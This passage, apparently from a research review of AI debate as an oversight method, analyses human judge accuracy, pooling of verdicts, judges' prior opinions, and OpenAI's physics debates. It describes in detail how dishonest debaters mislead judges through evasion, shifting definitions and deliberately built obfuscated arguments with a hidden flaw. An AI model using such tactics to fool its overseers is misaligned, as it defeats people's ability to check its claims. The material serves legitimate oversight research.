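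Liu and colleagues screened judges for attention instead of judgment. They recruited 400 people through the research platform Prolific, gave each one practice round with immediate feedback, and excluded 31 who failed a check on the story or read faster than 400 words per minute. They didn't require debating experience. Neither did Khan and colleagues, whose judges were still right in 88% of debates.

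### How much judges differed

Half of the New York judges were each right in at least 90% of the debates between people that they judged, compared with 84% for the whole group. Luck explains some of this spread. The 154 debates averaged about eight per judge, and a judge whose true accuracy is 84% has about a one-in-four chance of getting all eight right.

Michael and colleagues used a mixed-effects model to estimate how much judges really differ. It works with the log-odds of a correct verdict, ln(p / (1 − p)), and adds up four terms for judge j in condition s:

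log-odds = β₀ + βₛ + uⱼ + uⱼₛ.

Here β₀ is the average in debates between people, βₛ is the difference between that average and the average in condition s, uⱼ is the judge's general skill, and uⱼₛ is any extra strength or weakness the judge has in that condition. The estimate of β₀ is 1.8, and general skill has a variance of 0.2, or a standard deviation of about 0.45. A judge one standard deviation above average therefore has log-odds of 2.25, or 90% accuracy, and a judge one standard deviation below has log-odds of 1.35, or 79% accuracy.

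The same conversion works for the other conditions if general and condition-specific skill are uncorrelated, because their variances then add up.

| Condition | Judge one standard deviation below average | Average judge | Judge one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Consultancy with a person | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 60% | 79% | 90% |
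| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 52% | 86% | 97% |

Part of this pattern arises because the model uses human debate as the reference condition and allows no condition-specific skill there. If general and condition-specific skill are uncorrelated, judges must differ at least as much in every other condition as in human debate, but a negative correlation would shrink the spread in those conditions. With the strongest possible negative correlation, judges would differ about as little in human consultancy and GPT-4 debate as in human debate, or even less. Only GPT-4 consultancy would still show clearly more spread, from 64% to 95%. That estimate comes from only 76 sessions, about four per judge, and the study gives no margin of error.

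In Khan and colleagues' study, judges' accuracy, like their Brier scores, varied less in debate than in consultancy, again because of the sessions with dishonest consultants. Chance also contributes, because each judge had only about 11 of those sessions. If every judge had a 65% chance of being right in each one, their accuracy would still vary with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, twice as much as chance would produce over the roughly 23 debates each judged.

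Valentine, a co-author of that study, mentions a related check that the team left out of the paper. When GPT-4 judged the New York transcripts, it agreed with the human judges much more often on debates than on consultancies. Some of this difference is expected, because the formula above implies that more accurate judges agree more often.

Each of these results is weak, but all three suggest that a judge's individual skill matters most when no opponent can expose what the expert leaves out. GPT-4 also had peculiar weaknesses as a consultant, such as giving itself away when asked about the other answer. Judges who knew these weaknesses had a large advantage. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one.

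This is a reason to prefer debate when judges can't be chosen carefully, but the advantage probably depends on judges having a minimum level of ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that with language models as judges, debate improved on consultancy only above a certain level of capability. In Khan and colleagues' study, stronger model judges were much more accurate than weaker ones in debate but hardly better in consultancy, the opposite of the pattern among the human judges. The models differed far more in ability than a group of screened annotators does. The finding that skill matters less in debate may therefore hold only for judges who can already follow the arguments.

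### The two judges who were always right

The two best New York judges were right in all 36 of the debates between people that they judged. The study doesn't name them, but David Rein writes in *All of David Rein's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, that they were "Julian and I". Rein and Julian Michael are lead authors of the study.

Luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Two judges with 84% accuracy would get all 36 debates right between them only about 0.2% of the time, although the result is less surprising than that figure suggests because these two were singled out for doing best. They had helped design the experiment and had worked on it since the pilots, and they may have concentrated harder than a student paid by the hour. The data can't separate the effect of knowing the task from that of practice, effort or talent.

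The two authors who judged had an interest in the result. They did not know the correct answers while judging, so hoping that debate would work could not by itself make them right, but it could have made them try harder in debates than in consultancies, because a judge always knows which format it is. The other judges got about 94 of 118 debates right, or 80%, which is only six points above the 74% for consultancy. This comparison is not quite fair, because the consultancy figure still includes any sessions that the two authors judged. The mixed-effects model gives a better comparison because it accounts for who judged what, and in that model the advantage of debate only just remained significant.

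Their record is more useful as evidence of how accurate judges can be. A judge at the estimated ceiling of 92.5% would have about a 6% chance of getting 36 debates in a row right, so the true ceiling may be higher.

Rein guesses that more careful judges could raise accuracy in debate to at least 90%. To reach that level, they would have had to avoid about nine of the roughly 24 errors. This seems plausible, since the coders found nine debates in which the judge had missed a clear argument, though some of those judges might have erred anyway for other reasons. The success of two people who built the experiment doesn't show whether training could bring ordinary recruits to that level.

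### Whether practice or feedback helped

All of the New York judges received feedback, and all of Khan and colleagues' judges went through the same training. Neither study had an untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear how much the feedback or training improved accuracy. The effect of selection is also unclear, because the nine annotators whom Khan and colleagues rejected did not take part in the main test.

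The New York team began collecting debates in February 2023, added consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, and hired different people in spring and summer. Judges therefore tended to have more practice by the time they judged consultancies. If practice helps, this favoured consultancy, and debate's ten-point advantage is an underestimate. The change in staff could have widened or narrowed the gap.

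The group reviews probably contributed little to the 84% accuracy in debates between people. By the time the reviews became regular, the participants already had experience with such debates, and they mostly discussed consultancy and GPT-4.

Khan and colleagues' judges had a lot of practice without feedback. In seven pilot experiments before the main test, they made 2,362 judgments, or about 112 each. Their accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% throughout the pilots and the main test, which suggests that this practice did not improve it much. A small improvement could have gone unnoticed because the questions and the debaters changed between pilots.

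A learning curve, which tracks accuracy as judges gain experience, would help answer the question, but neither study includes one. The 2026 experiments by Liu and colleagues and in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cannot provide one, because each participant judged only one debate. Researchers could compare the first and second halves of each judge's sessions in the released New York debates. With about 77 debates in each half, accuracy would have to differ by about 17 points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and an average accuracy of 84% leaves little room for such a rise.

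Experiments with model judges give better evidence that correct answers help. When Khan and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo a few example debates with their correct answers, its accuracy rose by about six points. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse with examples, but it improved when the team trained it on the New York debates to predict the correct answer. Training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning lowered its accuracy. People and language models learn differently, so these results are at most a hint about human judges.

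A direct test would be to randomly assign new recruits to practise with the answers, practise without them or start immediately. All three groups would then judge the same finished transcripts, which would keep costs down because any number of people can read each one. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 85% to 90% would take nearly 700 judgments per group.

### Pooling several judgments

In Khan and colleagues' main test, four to eight people judged each question in each format, so the researchers could calculate how accurate the judges would have been as a group. For each group size, they took every possible set of that many judgments on a question, combined each set into one verdict, and averaged the results.

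They compared four ways of combining judgments: following the most confident judge, taking a simple majority, adding up the confidence given to each answer, and adding up the squares of those confidences. Suppose one judge is 95% confident in answer A, while two others lean towards B and give A 45% and 40%. A majority vote picks B, but adding up the confidences picks A, by 180 to 120, because the two judges who prefer B are barely sure of it.

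All four methods improved accuracy in both debate and consultancy, and the two that added up confidences worked best. In debate, they raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, with the highest figure coming from six judgments. With 47 questions, 98% means the group got about one wrong. The 95% confidence interval for such a result runs from about 89% to almost 100%, and the 98% is also the best of several results.

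Pooling works well only if judges make mistakes on different questions. If every judge got the same 12% of questions wrong, a group would do no better than one person. If each judge is right 88% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 96% of the time and a majority of five 98.6%. The observed gains come close to this, so there can be only a few questions that most of their judges got wrong.

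It is less clear whether pooling corrected the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. Each judge read a newly generated debate, so if the honest debater overlooked the best quote in one, it may have found it in the next. Pooling six judges therefore also pooled six attempts by the debaters. Khan and colleagues leave open which matters more, but the honest debaters often used evidence poorly, which suggests that the extra attempts matter a good deal.

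In one experiment, researchers had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times and took the majority vote. This raised accuracy by four percentage points, removing 19% of the model's errors, and using more than three votes added nothing. The human groups removed well over half of their errors. One model probably misses the same things each time it votes, so different people reading the same transcript might correct one another more often.

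Researchers could settle this by giving some groups one shared transcript and others a separate transcript for each member. If the groups sharing a transcript did just as well, a single debate with several readers would be enough. If they did worse, it would be better to spend the money on more debates.

Pooling has an additional benefit for consultancy. The consultant's side varied at random between sessions, so a group of judges usually included some who had heard the case for A and some who had heard the case for B. Combining their verdicts partly makes up for each judge hearing only one side, although the consultants never answer each other. Pooled debate was still more accurate than pooled consultancy.

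*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested panels of three to seven judges who either voted independently or deliberated. Weighted voting worked best for people, raising accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, compared with 57.6% for single judges. The percentages would fit samples of 72 and 92 judgments. If so, the eight-point advantage of voting over a single judge has a margin of error of about 15 points and could be due to chance. No method of combining judgments significantly improved the accuracy of language models, even in larger panels.

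Deliberation can also spread mistakes. In panels of similar judges, minority members who started out right gave up their answer more often than minority members who started out wrong corrected theirs. This happened even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. A team that wants its judges to discuss a debate could record each judge's verdict first, so that it can still count the correct votes of judges who are later talked out of them.

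## Judges who start with an opinion

The New York judges nearly always started close to 50%, because they did not know the story. Some judges went wrong by following a hunch about how a character would behave, but they had only just formed that hunch. We can therefore learn little from the two main studies about people who have held a view for years.

Later research suggests that debate helps judges who start with an opinion, mainly because it stops a lone adviser from talking them out of correct answers. Judges who were confident in a wrong answer usually stayed wrong.

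### Mainstream and sceptical judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested people with opposing views on COVID-19. They surveyed 650 candidates on Prolific and selected 68 after several rounds of screening. Half agreed with the scientific consensus, and half were sceptical of it.

The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Rahman and colleagues point out that someone with sound general beliefs can still get such a claim wrong, for example by rejecting it because they support masks. Before any discussion, mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate, at roughly 64% and 61%.

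In each session, the judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, then argued for "true" and "false", citing sources the researchers had supplied. After both had spoken, the judge could question either one, point out a problem or ask for clarification. There were three rounds, and the debaters could answer the judge's comments from the first two. In consultancy, a single copy of GPT-4o argued for a randomly assigned side. It presented its case in the first round, answered the judge's questions in the second and gave its final evidence in the third, so debate may have given judges one more chance to get an answer.

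The researchers collected 448 consultancies and 448 debates. Participants completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, which suggests that all 68 participants judged consultancies but only about 51 judged debates. If so, the two formats did not have exactly the same judges.

### What the reported gains measure

The abstract reports an improvement of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. These figures are the differences between accuracy after debate and accuracy after consultancy, not gains from before a debate to after it.

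| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead in final accuracy | Debate's lead in improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points | 8.3 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points | 2.0 points |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both camps. Its lead over consultancy differs between them because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. The last column adjusts for small differences in starting accuracy, which reduces debate's lead among sceptics to two points.

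The 4.7-point lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and its margin of error is about nine points in either direction. It is also unclear whether debate's lead differs between the camps, because Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.13). The result for all judges together is statistically significant (p < 0.01).

### How a lone adviser changed minds

Rahman and colleagues split the consultancies by whether the consultant agreed with the judge's first answer and whether the consultant was right. Readers can calculate from their figures how often judges ended up agreeing with the consultant.

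| | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant agreed with the judge's first answer | 90% of 135 sessions | 81% of 90 sessions |
| Consultant disagreed with it | 75% of 83 sessions | 51% of 140 sessions |

Judges who started with an opinion were hardly stubborn about it. They gave up their first answer in 60% of the sessions in which the consultant opposed it, and about half the time even when they had been right and the consultant was wrong. The paper, however, says that disagreement often made judges resist.

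Judges did respond somewhat differently to arguments for and against their initial opinion. When the consultant argued against it, judges were 24 percentage points more likely to side with a consultant who was right than with one who was wrong. When the consultant argued for it, the gap was only nine points. This pattern would appear if people examined opposing arguments more closely, but the difference between the two gaps is only borderline significant with these sample sizes.

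Mainstream judges were easier to mislead than sceptics. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer talked them out of a correct answer in 61% of sessions, compared with 39% for sceptics. Sceptics may also have been warier of a confident AI adviser, but the study did not test this.

Debate made such reversals less common among mainstream judges, who went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. They went from wrong to right in roughly 15% of sessions in both formats. So debate's whole advantage for this group came from judges keeping correct answers. An opponent seems to have helped mainly by showing judges that there was a good case for their original answer.

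### Confident mistakes

Judges who are confident in a wrong answer should be the hardest to help. Rahman and colleagues grouped sessions by the judge's initial confidence and measured how often judges corrected a wrong first answer.

| Initial confidence | Wrong answers corrected in debate | Wrong answers corrected in consultancy | Right answers lost in debate | Right answers lost in consultancy |
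|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| 40 to 70 | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| Above 70 | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

Judges who were confidently wrong before a debate were still wrong after it two-thirds of the time. Consultancy corrected slightly more of these mistakes, but none of the differences in correction rates is significant. A consultant who happens to be right can argue unopposed, whereas in a debate someone always defends the judge's mistake. Someone also always defends a judge's right answer, which helps the judge keep it. This effect is much clearer in the table, where judges at every level of confidence abandoned significantly fewer right answers in debate than in consultancy.

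Judges in both formats were overconfident after the session, especially when they rated their confidence above 80. People judging debates about stories had mostly been underconfident. Part of the overconfidence probably came from the opinions judges started with. The published rates imply that when judges' initial confidence was above 70, their initial opinions were right only about 70% of the time.

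Debate still produced better confidence ratings. The Brier score was 0.231 after debate but 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than always answering 50%. Debate's higher accuracy explains only part of this gap. A judge who always stated a confidence equal to the group's accuracy would score 0.21 after debate and 0.24 after consultancy, a difference of 0.03 instead of 0.10. So after consultancy, judges' confidence either matched their accuracy less well or distinguished less well between their right and wrong answers.

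The scores are rough. Some judges chose an answer and then rated their confidence in it below 40. They can't have meant these ratings as probabilities, because on a true-or-false question, a person who gives an answer less than a 50% chance should choose the other one.

### Climate claims and simulated judges

An early version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, from June 2025, used only language models to judge claims about climate change. The published version's abstract also covers human judges on this topic, and reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The 10-point lead matches the COVID-19 result, so the 4-point lead presumably comes from the climate claims. A 4-point lead would be hard to distinguish from chance, because the margin of error would be about six points even with 448 sessions per format.

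Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants and had it judge debates in their place. With these personas, it judged 77.3% of debates correctly, or 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona. Without a persona it judged 69.8% correctly, and human judges got 70.1% right.

These simulated judges are poor evidence about people with opinions. Personas made GPT-4o more accurate, but they didn't bring its verdicts closer to those of the people they described. In debates, it agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one.

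### When the judge trusts the adviser

A judge can also start with an opinion about the adviser. This hardly matters in most debate experiments, because judges know that each expert is as likely to be wrong as right. But someone who uses an AI system every day knows that it is usually right, and may therefore accept its errors.

*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, tested people in this position. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then saw an answer written by GPT-4, which the researchers described as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was correct on 75% of the questions. Participants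 revised their probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools, and gave a final judgment.

Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on what to research to check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time and the other half 74%, a difference that is not significant. Anyone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%, without the research, which took roughly 16 hours.

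After the research, participants trusted GPT-4's answers more than before, including the wrong ones. Their written explanations help show why. Many had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as confirmation. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, leaned towards GPT-4's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

After their research, the judges were still somewhat able to tell when GPT-4 was wrong. Between their first and last estimates, they moved towards its answer even when it was wrong, but less than when it was right.

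### Whether the added confidence was a mistake

Finding no contradiction can be a good reason to become more confident. Suppose an adviser is right 75% of the time, and research exposes one in five of its wrong answers but never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no problem should raise their confidence to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79%.

This person will sometimes reason correctly and still become more confident in a wrong answer. But their average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall. Their confidence rises to 79% in four cases out of five and drops to zero in the fifth, for an average of 63%. Any kind of evidence that a person weighs correctly will, on average, lower their confidence in false answers.

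Average confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose, so Recchia and colleagues reasonably suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. But GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and the material available online may have been unusually misleading for some of them. Participants may also have hesitated to trust GPT-4 at first, then trusted it more as they thought about the question. A group that waited 20 minutes without doing research would have helped separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

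### How close this comes to debate

In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4 had no opponent and participants could not question it. The setup resembles a consultancy in which the expert argues for its own answer and the judge can look things up. In a debate, an opponent is meant to supply the evidence these participants failed to find against the answer they already trusted. The experiment shows why an opponent might be needed, but it did not test whether one would have been enough.

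In a preliminary experiment that came closer to debate, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an older model. Half of them also read one argument for each answer, with no rebuttals. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other half and 75% for the model on its own. Each group gave about 384 answers, so the margin of error on the four-point difference is more than six points, and it is unclear whether the arguments helped.

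A closer test would show judges the AI system's own answer, tell them how reliable the system usually is, and then hold a full debate. Recchia and colleagues recommend that other researchers consider showing judges the system's answer, because judges will often know or guess it anyway. For example, someone judging whether a capable AI system is telling the truth about its goals already knows what the system claims, and may be used to the system being right.

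### Whether questions help or feed the opinion

A judge with an opinion can use questions to test it or to collect support for it. In a COVID-19 debate, the judge might ask the debater they disagree with for the best evidence, or ask the one they agree with for another reason to agree. Neither study shows which kind of question judges tended to ask. Rahman and colleagues analysed the AI advisers' persuasive tactics but did not report an analysis of the judges' questions in their main results. Recchia and colleagues' main experiment did not include any conversation.

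The research suggestions in that experiment are the nearest substitute, because they were questions meant to expose wrong answers. Participants who received them trusted GPT-4's wrong answers just as much as participants who didn't, and trusted its right answers slightly less. This was partly because many of the suggestions were poor. Specialists judged that only 39% of those for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Checking an answer with poor questions can apparently make people more doubtful without making them better at finding errors.

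Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed conversations from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people questioned a language model before answering. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that test factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and people who sent none did best. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. On questions about long stories, the number of messages was not significantly related to accuracy in either version.

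People probably asked more when a question was hard and answered at once when they already knew the answer, so their questioning did not necessarily cause their errors. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's claims. This strategy does better than either the person or the model alone, but it fails when the model is wrong about something the person doesn't know. Message counts also don't show whether someone was challenging the model or seeking reassurance.

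Rahman and colleagues have released their data. Coders who did not know the correct answers could use it to mark whether the judge put each question to the debater they agreed with or to the opponent, and whether the judge was asking for support or raising an objection. If judges who challenged their own side corrected more of their mistakes, researchers could randomly assign new judges to ask their own side at least one challenging question. Random assignment matters because judges who choose to challenge their own side may simply be more open-minded.

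Judges could also state their reasons at the start, so that the debaters know what to answer. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used this approach with people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant wrote down why they believed it, and the AI received this explanation as the opening message, so it could respond to that person's evidence. But this AI had instructions to argue against the conspiracy theory. In a debate, the dishonest debater would also read the judge's reasons, and could use them to defend a mistaken belief the judge already held.

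## Judges who lack the skill the question requires

A judge with an open mind and all the relevant facts may still be unable to follow the reasoning in a debate. A quote about a planted invoice can give missing information to a judge who has not read "The Cool War", but a quote cannot give a judge who knows no physics the skill to follow a physics argument.

Researchers can test whether judges lack skill or only information by showing them everything the debaters see and giving them plenty of time. Most people who read a QuALITY story at leisure can answer the hard questions about it. But people still get some physics puzzles wrong after reading every word, even when the puzzle is only two sentences long.

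There is little evidence on human judges who lack the necessary skill. It comes mainly from experiments for which OpenAI reported problems instead of accuracy rates, and from two small pilots with computer code. The OpenAI experiments suggest that dishonest debaters can exploit a judge's lack of skill even when the judge is careful and asks questions.

### OpenAI's physics debates

In late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI had people debate puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and melts into that same weight. *Writeup* explains that the team also tried questions about hidden texts but preferred physics because its concepts confused the judges. They wanted judges to choose correctly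 more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate.

The first debates used free text, and the online workers who judged them rushed. The team then found better judges and let them interact with the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

Dishonest debaters were too good at avoiding the point. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a different question. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered. A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way, then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer.

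### Rules against evasion

The team replaced free text with a series of increasingly narrow rounds. In each round, both debaters make an argument of two to four claims and object to parts of the other's argument. A debater may concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the rounds continue until no challenges remain or the debate reaches a limit. The judge then decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the whole debate.

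The team told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. If both debaters accept a claim, the judge can treat it as true, and a debater should lose if the other exposes them as misleading. With these instructions, judges don't have to weigh two long arguments that they may not understand.

Short claims created a new problem because they left debaters too little space to define their terms. In the iceberg puzzle, the dishonest debater argued that when the trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the tub does not overflow because the air no longer takes up space below the waterline. If "the iceberg" includes the air, the total displacement does not increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning answered the latest objection, and a judge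 who knew little physics might not notice.

The team's solution was cross-examination. A debater may question copies of the opponent, each taken at the moment the opponent made a claim. A copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it cannot adjust its answer to suit the opponent's later arguments. The honest debater can ask the copies whether the iceberg's displacement includes the air. If they answer consistently, the honest debater attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If they contradict each other, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning takes none of the judge's time, and the questioner is an expert who knows which term needs a definition.

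Because human debaters can't be copied as an AI system can, the team went back to an earlier point in the debate whenever an answer surprised the questioner. In a later version, they brought in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed claim.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, list several more problems and the rules they added by the end of 2020.

| What a dishonest debater could do | Rule against it |
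|---|---|
| Make true claims that are misleading when combined | Debaters can devote the next round to whether the claims support the answer |
| Return to the same question endlessly | Choosing the next topic costs a debater a small part of their score |
| Claim 99.99% certainty when 98% is justified | A proper scoring rule replaces winning and losing |

Most later experiments with human judges went back to free text. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of that format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

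### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

All these rules rely on the honest debater knowing which step to attack. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument so long and complicated that neither side knows where the mistake is. They call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false, but can only tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere.

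Elizabeth Barnes had already run into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She knew that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the faulty step.

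Such arguments can be built deliberately. Suppose a debater has to defend a false conclusion, F. The debater picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim fails because F is false, and if A is false, the first fails. An honest debater who does not know whether A is true cannot tell which claim to attack. The dishonest debater can then defend each claim with two more, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, and only one is false.

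A judge who checks a few of these steps learns almost nothing. Suppose the judge initially thinks that an argument with n steps is equally likely to be sound or to contain one hidden flaw. The judge then checks k steps at random, makes no mistakes, and finds nothing wrong. The probability that the argument is sound is now

1 / (1 + (1 − k/n)).

After checking ten of the 1,024 steps, the judge should be 50.2% sure. The judge would have to check about 910 to be 90% sure.

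Real physics arguments are shorter but cause similar trouble. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for comparison and reached around 30 steps with less than half complete. At the ends of the branches, the honest and dishonest debaters differed by a few percentage points at most, for example 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. People are unlikely to manage this, given how often the New York judges were wrong when nearly certain.

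If judges distrusted every long argument, they would reject many honest ones. An expert may see the answer quickly thanks to years of practice, yet need dozens of steps to justify it to a layperson. The honest debater could warn the judge that the opponent's approach is suspicious, but the judge cannot check this warning if it rests on a feeling that such approaches usually get messy.

These difficulties also limit what debate can achieve in theory. In the complexity model from the 2018 proposal, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, but only if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have realistic limits, judges can trust only answers to problems in a much smaller class, MA. These are roughly the problems for which a debater could write out the whole proof and the judge could check it.

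Newer protocols avoid obfuscated arguments for problems that are "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of individual steps do not change the answer much. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol with worst-case guarantees for such problems, simpler than an earlier one that covered them. An argument that needs all of its 1,024 steps is not stable. If each step independently has a 99.99% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90% chance, but this falls to 36% if each step has a 99.9% chance. The guarantees also apply to a formal model of debate and do not establish how well people judge the individual steps.

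Barnes and Christiano believe they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. But they did not systematically ask other experts to look for the flaws, and they do not report how often judges accepted the arguments. Their work shows a plausible way for debate to fail, but not how often it would. They are less sure that the tactic matters in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater has easier ways to cause confusion.

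### Why the New York debates do not settle the question

Michael and colleagues write that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their debates about stories. Their error analysis supports this, since they tagged only 4% of the wrongly decided debates, probably a single one, as confusing even for an attentive judge. They say that their debaters could quote evidence and answer the judge's questions, while the physics debates allowed neither. But the early free-text physics debates did let judges interact with the debaters, and those failed too.

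The difference in subject matter may matter more. An honest debater who has read the story can usually find the passage that contradicts a lie, and the judge can understand it. A claim about a character's motives seldom depends on 30 separate steps. The student debaters may also never have tried to build an obfuscated argument. Their debates show that judges can settle disputes when a few short quotes are enough, but they are little evidence about disputes that require long reasoning.

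Michael and colleagues recommend watching for the problem on harder questions. They also point out that some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition, comes from seeing many examples and may have no short justification. A debater with such knowledge could be right and still have nothing convincing to show the judge.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes somewhat closer to testing judges who lack the required skill. Its judges were not experts in the subjects, and no story was hidden from them. The debaters were copies of a capable model, Claude Opus 4.5. But the questions were still mainly about facts. One asked whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research.

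In an additional experiment, judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic, which better tests whether they had understood the subject. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the researchers describe as the benefit of debate carrying over. But the rise was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0) and could easily be due to chance.

### Non-programmers judging code

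In 2024, researchers at New York University tested judges who had all the information but no programming experience. The judges saw a short function, an input, and two possible outputs, one of which GPT-4 had made up. Language models argued over which output was correct, in debates and consultancies. The judges could also search the web.

The researchers ran two pilots with five judges who had all taken part in Khan and colleagues' experiments. In each pilot, every judge did two debates and two consultancies. The first pilot used GPT-4-Turbo and fairly easy functions. The second used Claude 3 Opus and harder functions, at the level of a job interview. In the second pilot, the researchers also gave the models a step-by-step record of the program running, to make the arguments more concrete. For the dishonest side, another copy of Claude altered the record to support the wrong answer.

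The judges' explanations show that they often coped without training. One worked through the function and solved it. Others noticed contradictions or absurd claims. For example, one function counted sentences beginning with the word "I", and a consultant had to argue that it would find one in "Hello world". The consultant defended this answer as "abstract" and metaphorical, which the judge took as a sign of dishonesty. In the second pilot, a consultant claimed that 14 was less than 5. Judges visited fewer than one website per session on average.

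Another judge, though not very confident, believed the consultant because the evidence stayed the same however the judge asked. The consultant repeatedly said that the function produced the list 0, 1, infinity, 2, and that the answer was therefore 2. The answer was correct, but the third item in the list should have been 4. The judge could not check the calculation, and a consultant who lied consistently would have passed the same test.

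The researchers stopped the project because the models were not good enough. On easy questions, the models argued poorly for wrong answers, and on harder ones, both sides made too many mistakes. Judges did so well in consultancy that there was little deception for an opponent to expose. The researchers did not consider this a negative result for debate, and ten debates per pilot were too few to show one. If judges get eight out of ten right, their true accuracy could be from about 49% to 94%.

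Current models are much better at code, so honest debaters should now make fewer mistakes. Getting a model to argue well for a wrong answer may still be difficult. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* explicitly instructed its debaters to keep to their assigned side's general position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards agreement.

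### What experiments with model judges add

Elasky and colleagues ran debates between a proposer and a critic. The judge could also see the whole problem, but it was a weaker language model from the same family as the debaters. After adding mathematics to their code and logic problems, the researchers found that debate improved on consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subjects, mainly by making judges reject more wrong solutions.

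They conclude that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of trusting them. Where debate failed, the judges tended to summarize the arguments, and they made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did check something. In the code experiments where debate failed, judges checked far less often once a critic was present.

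It is hard to tell how much each condition matters, because in the original five combinations both held for the most capable models and both failed for the others. General ability could therefore explain the pattern. Even judges that benefited from debate seem to have trusted the critic heavily. The table shows their recall, the share of cases they identified correctly.

| Judge model | Did debate help? | Recall when the critic was right | Recall when the critic was wrong |
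|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Yes, in code and mathematics | 87.5% | 46.6% |
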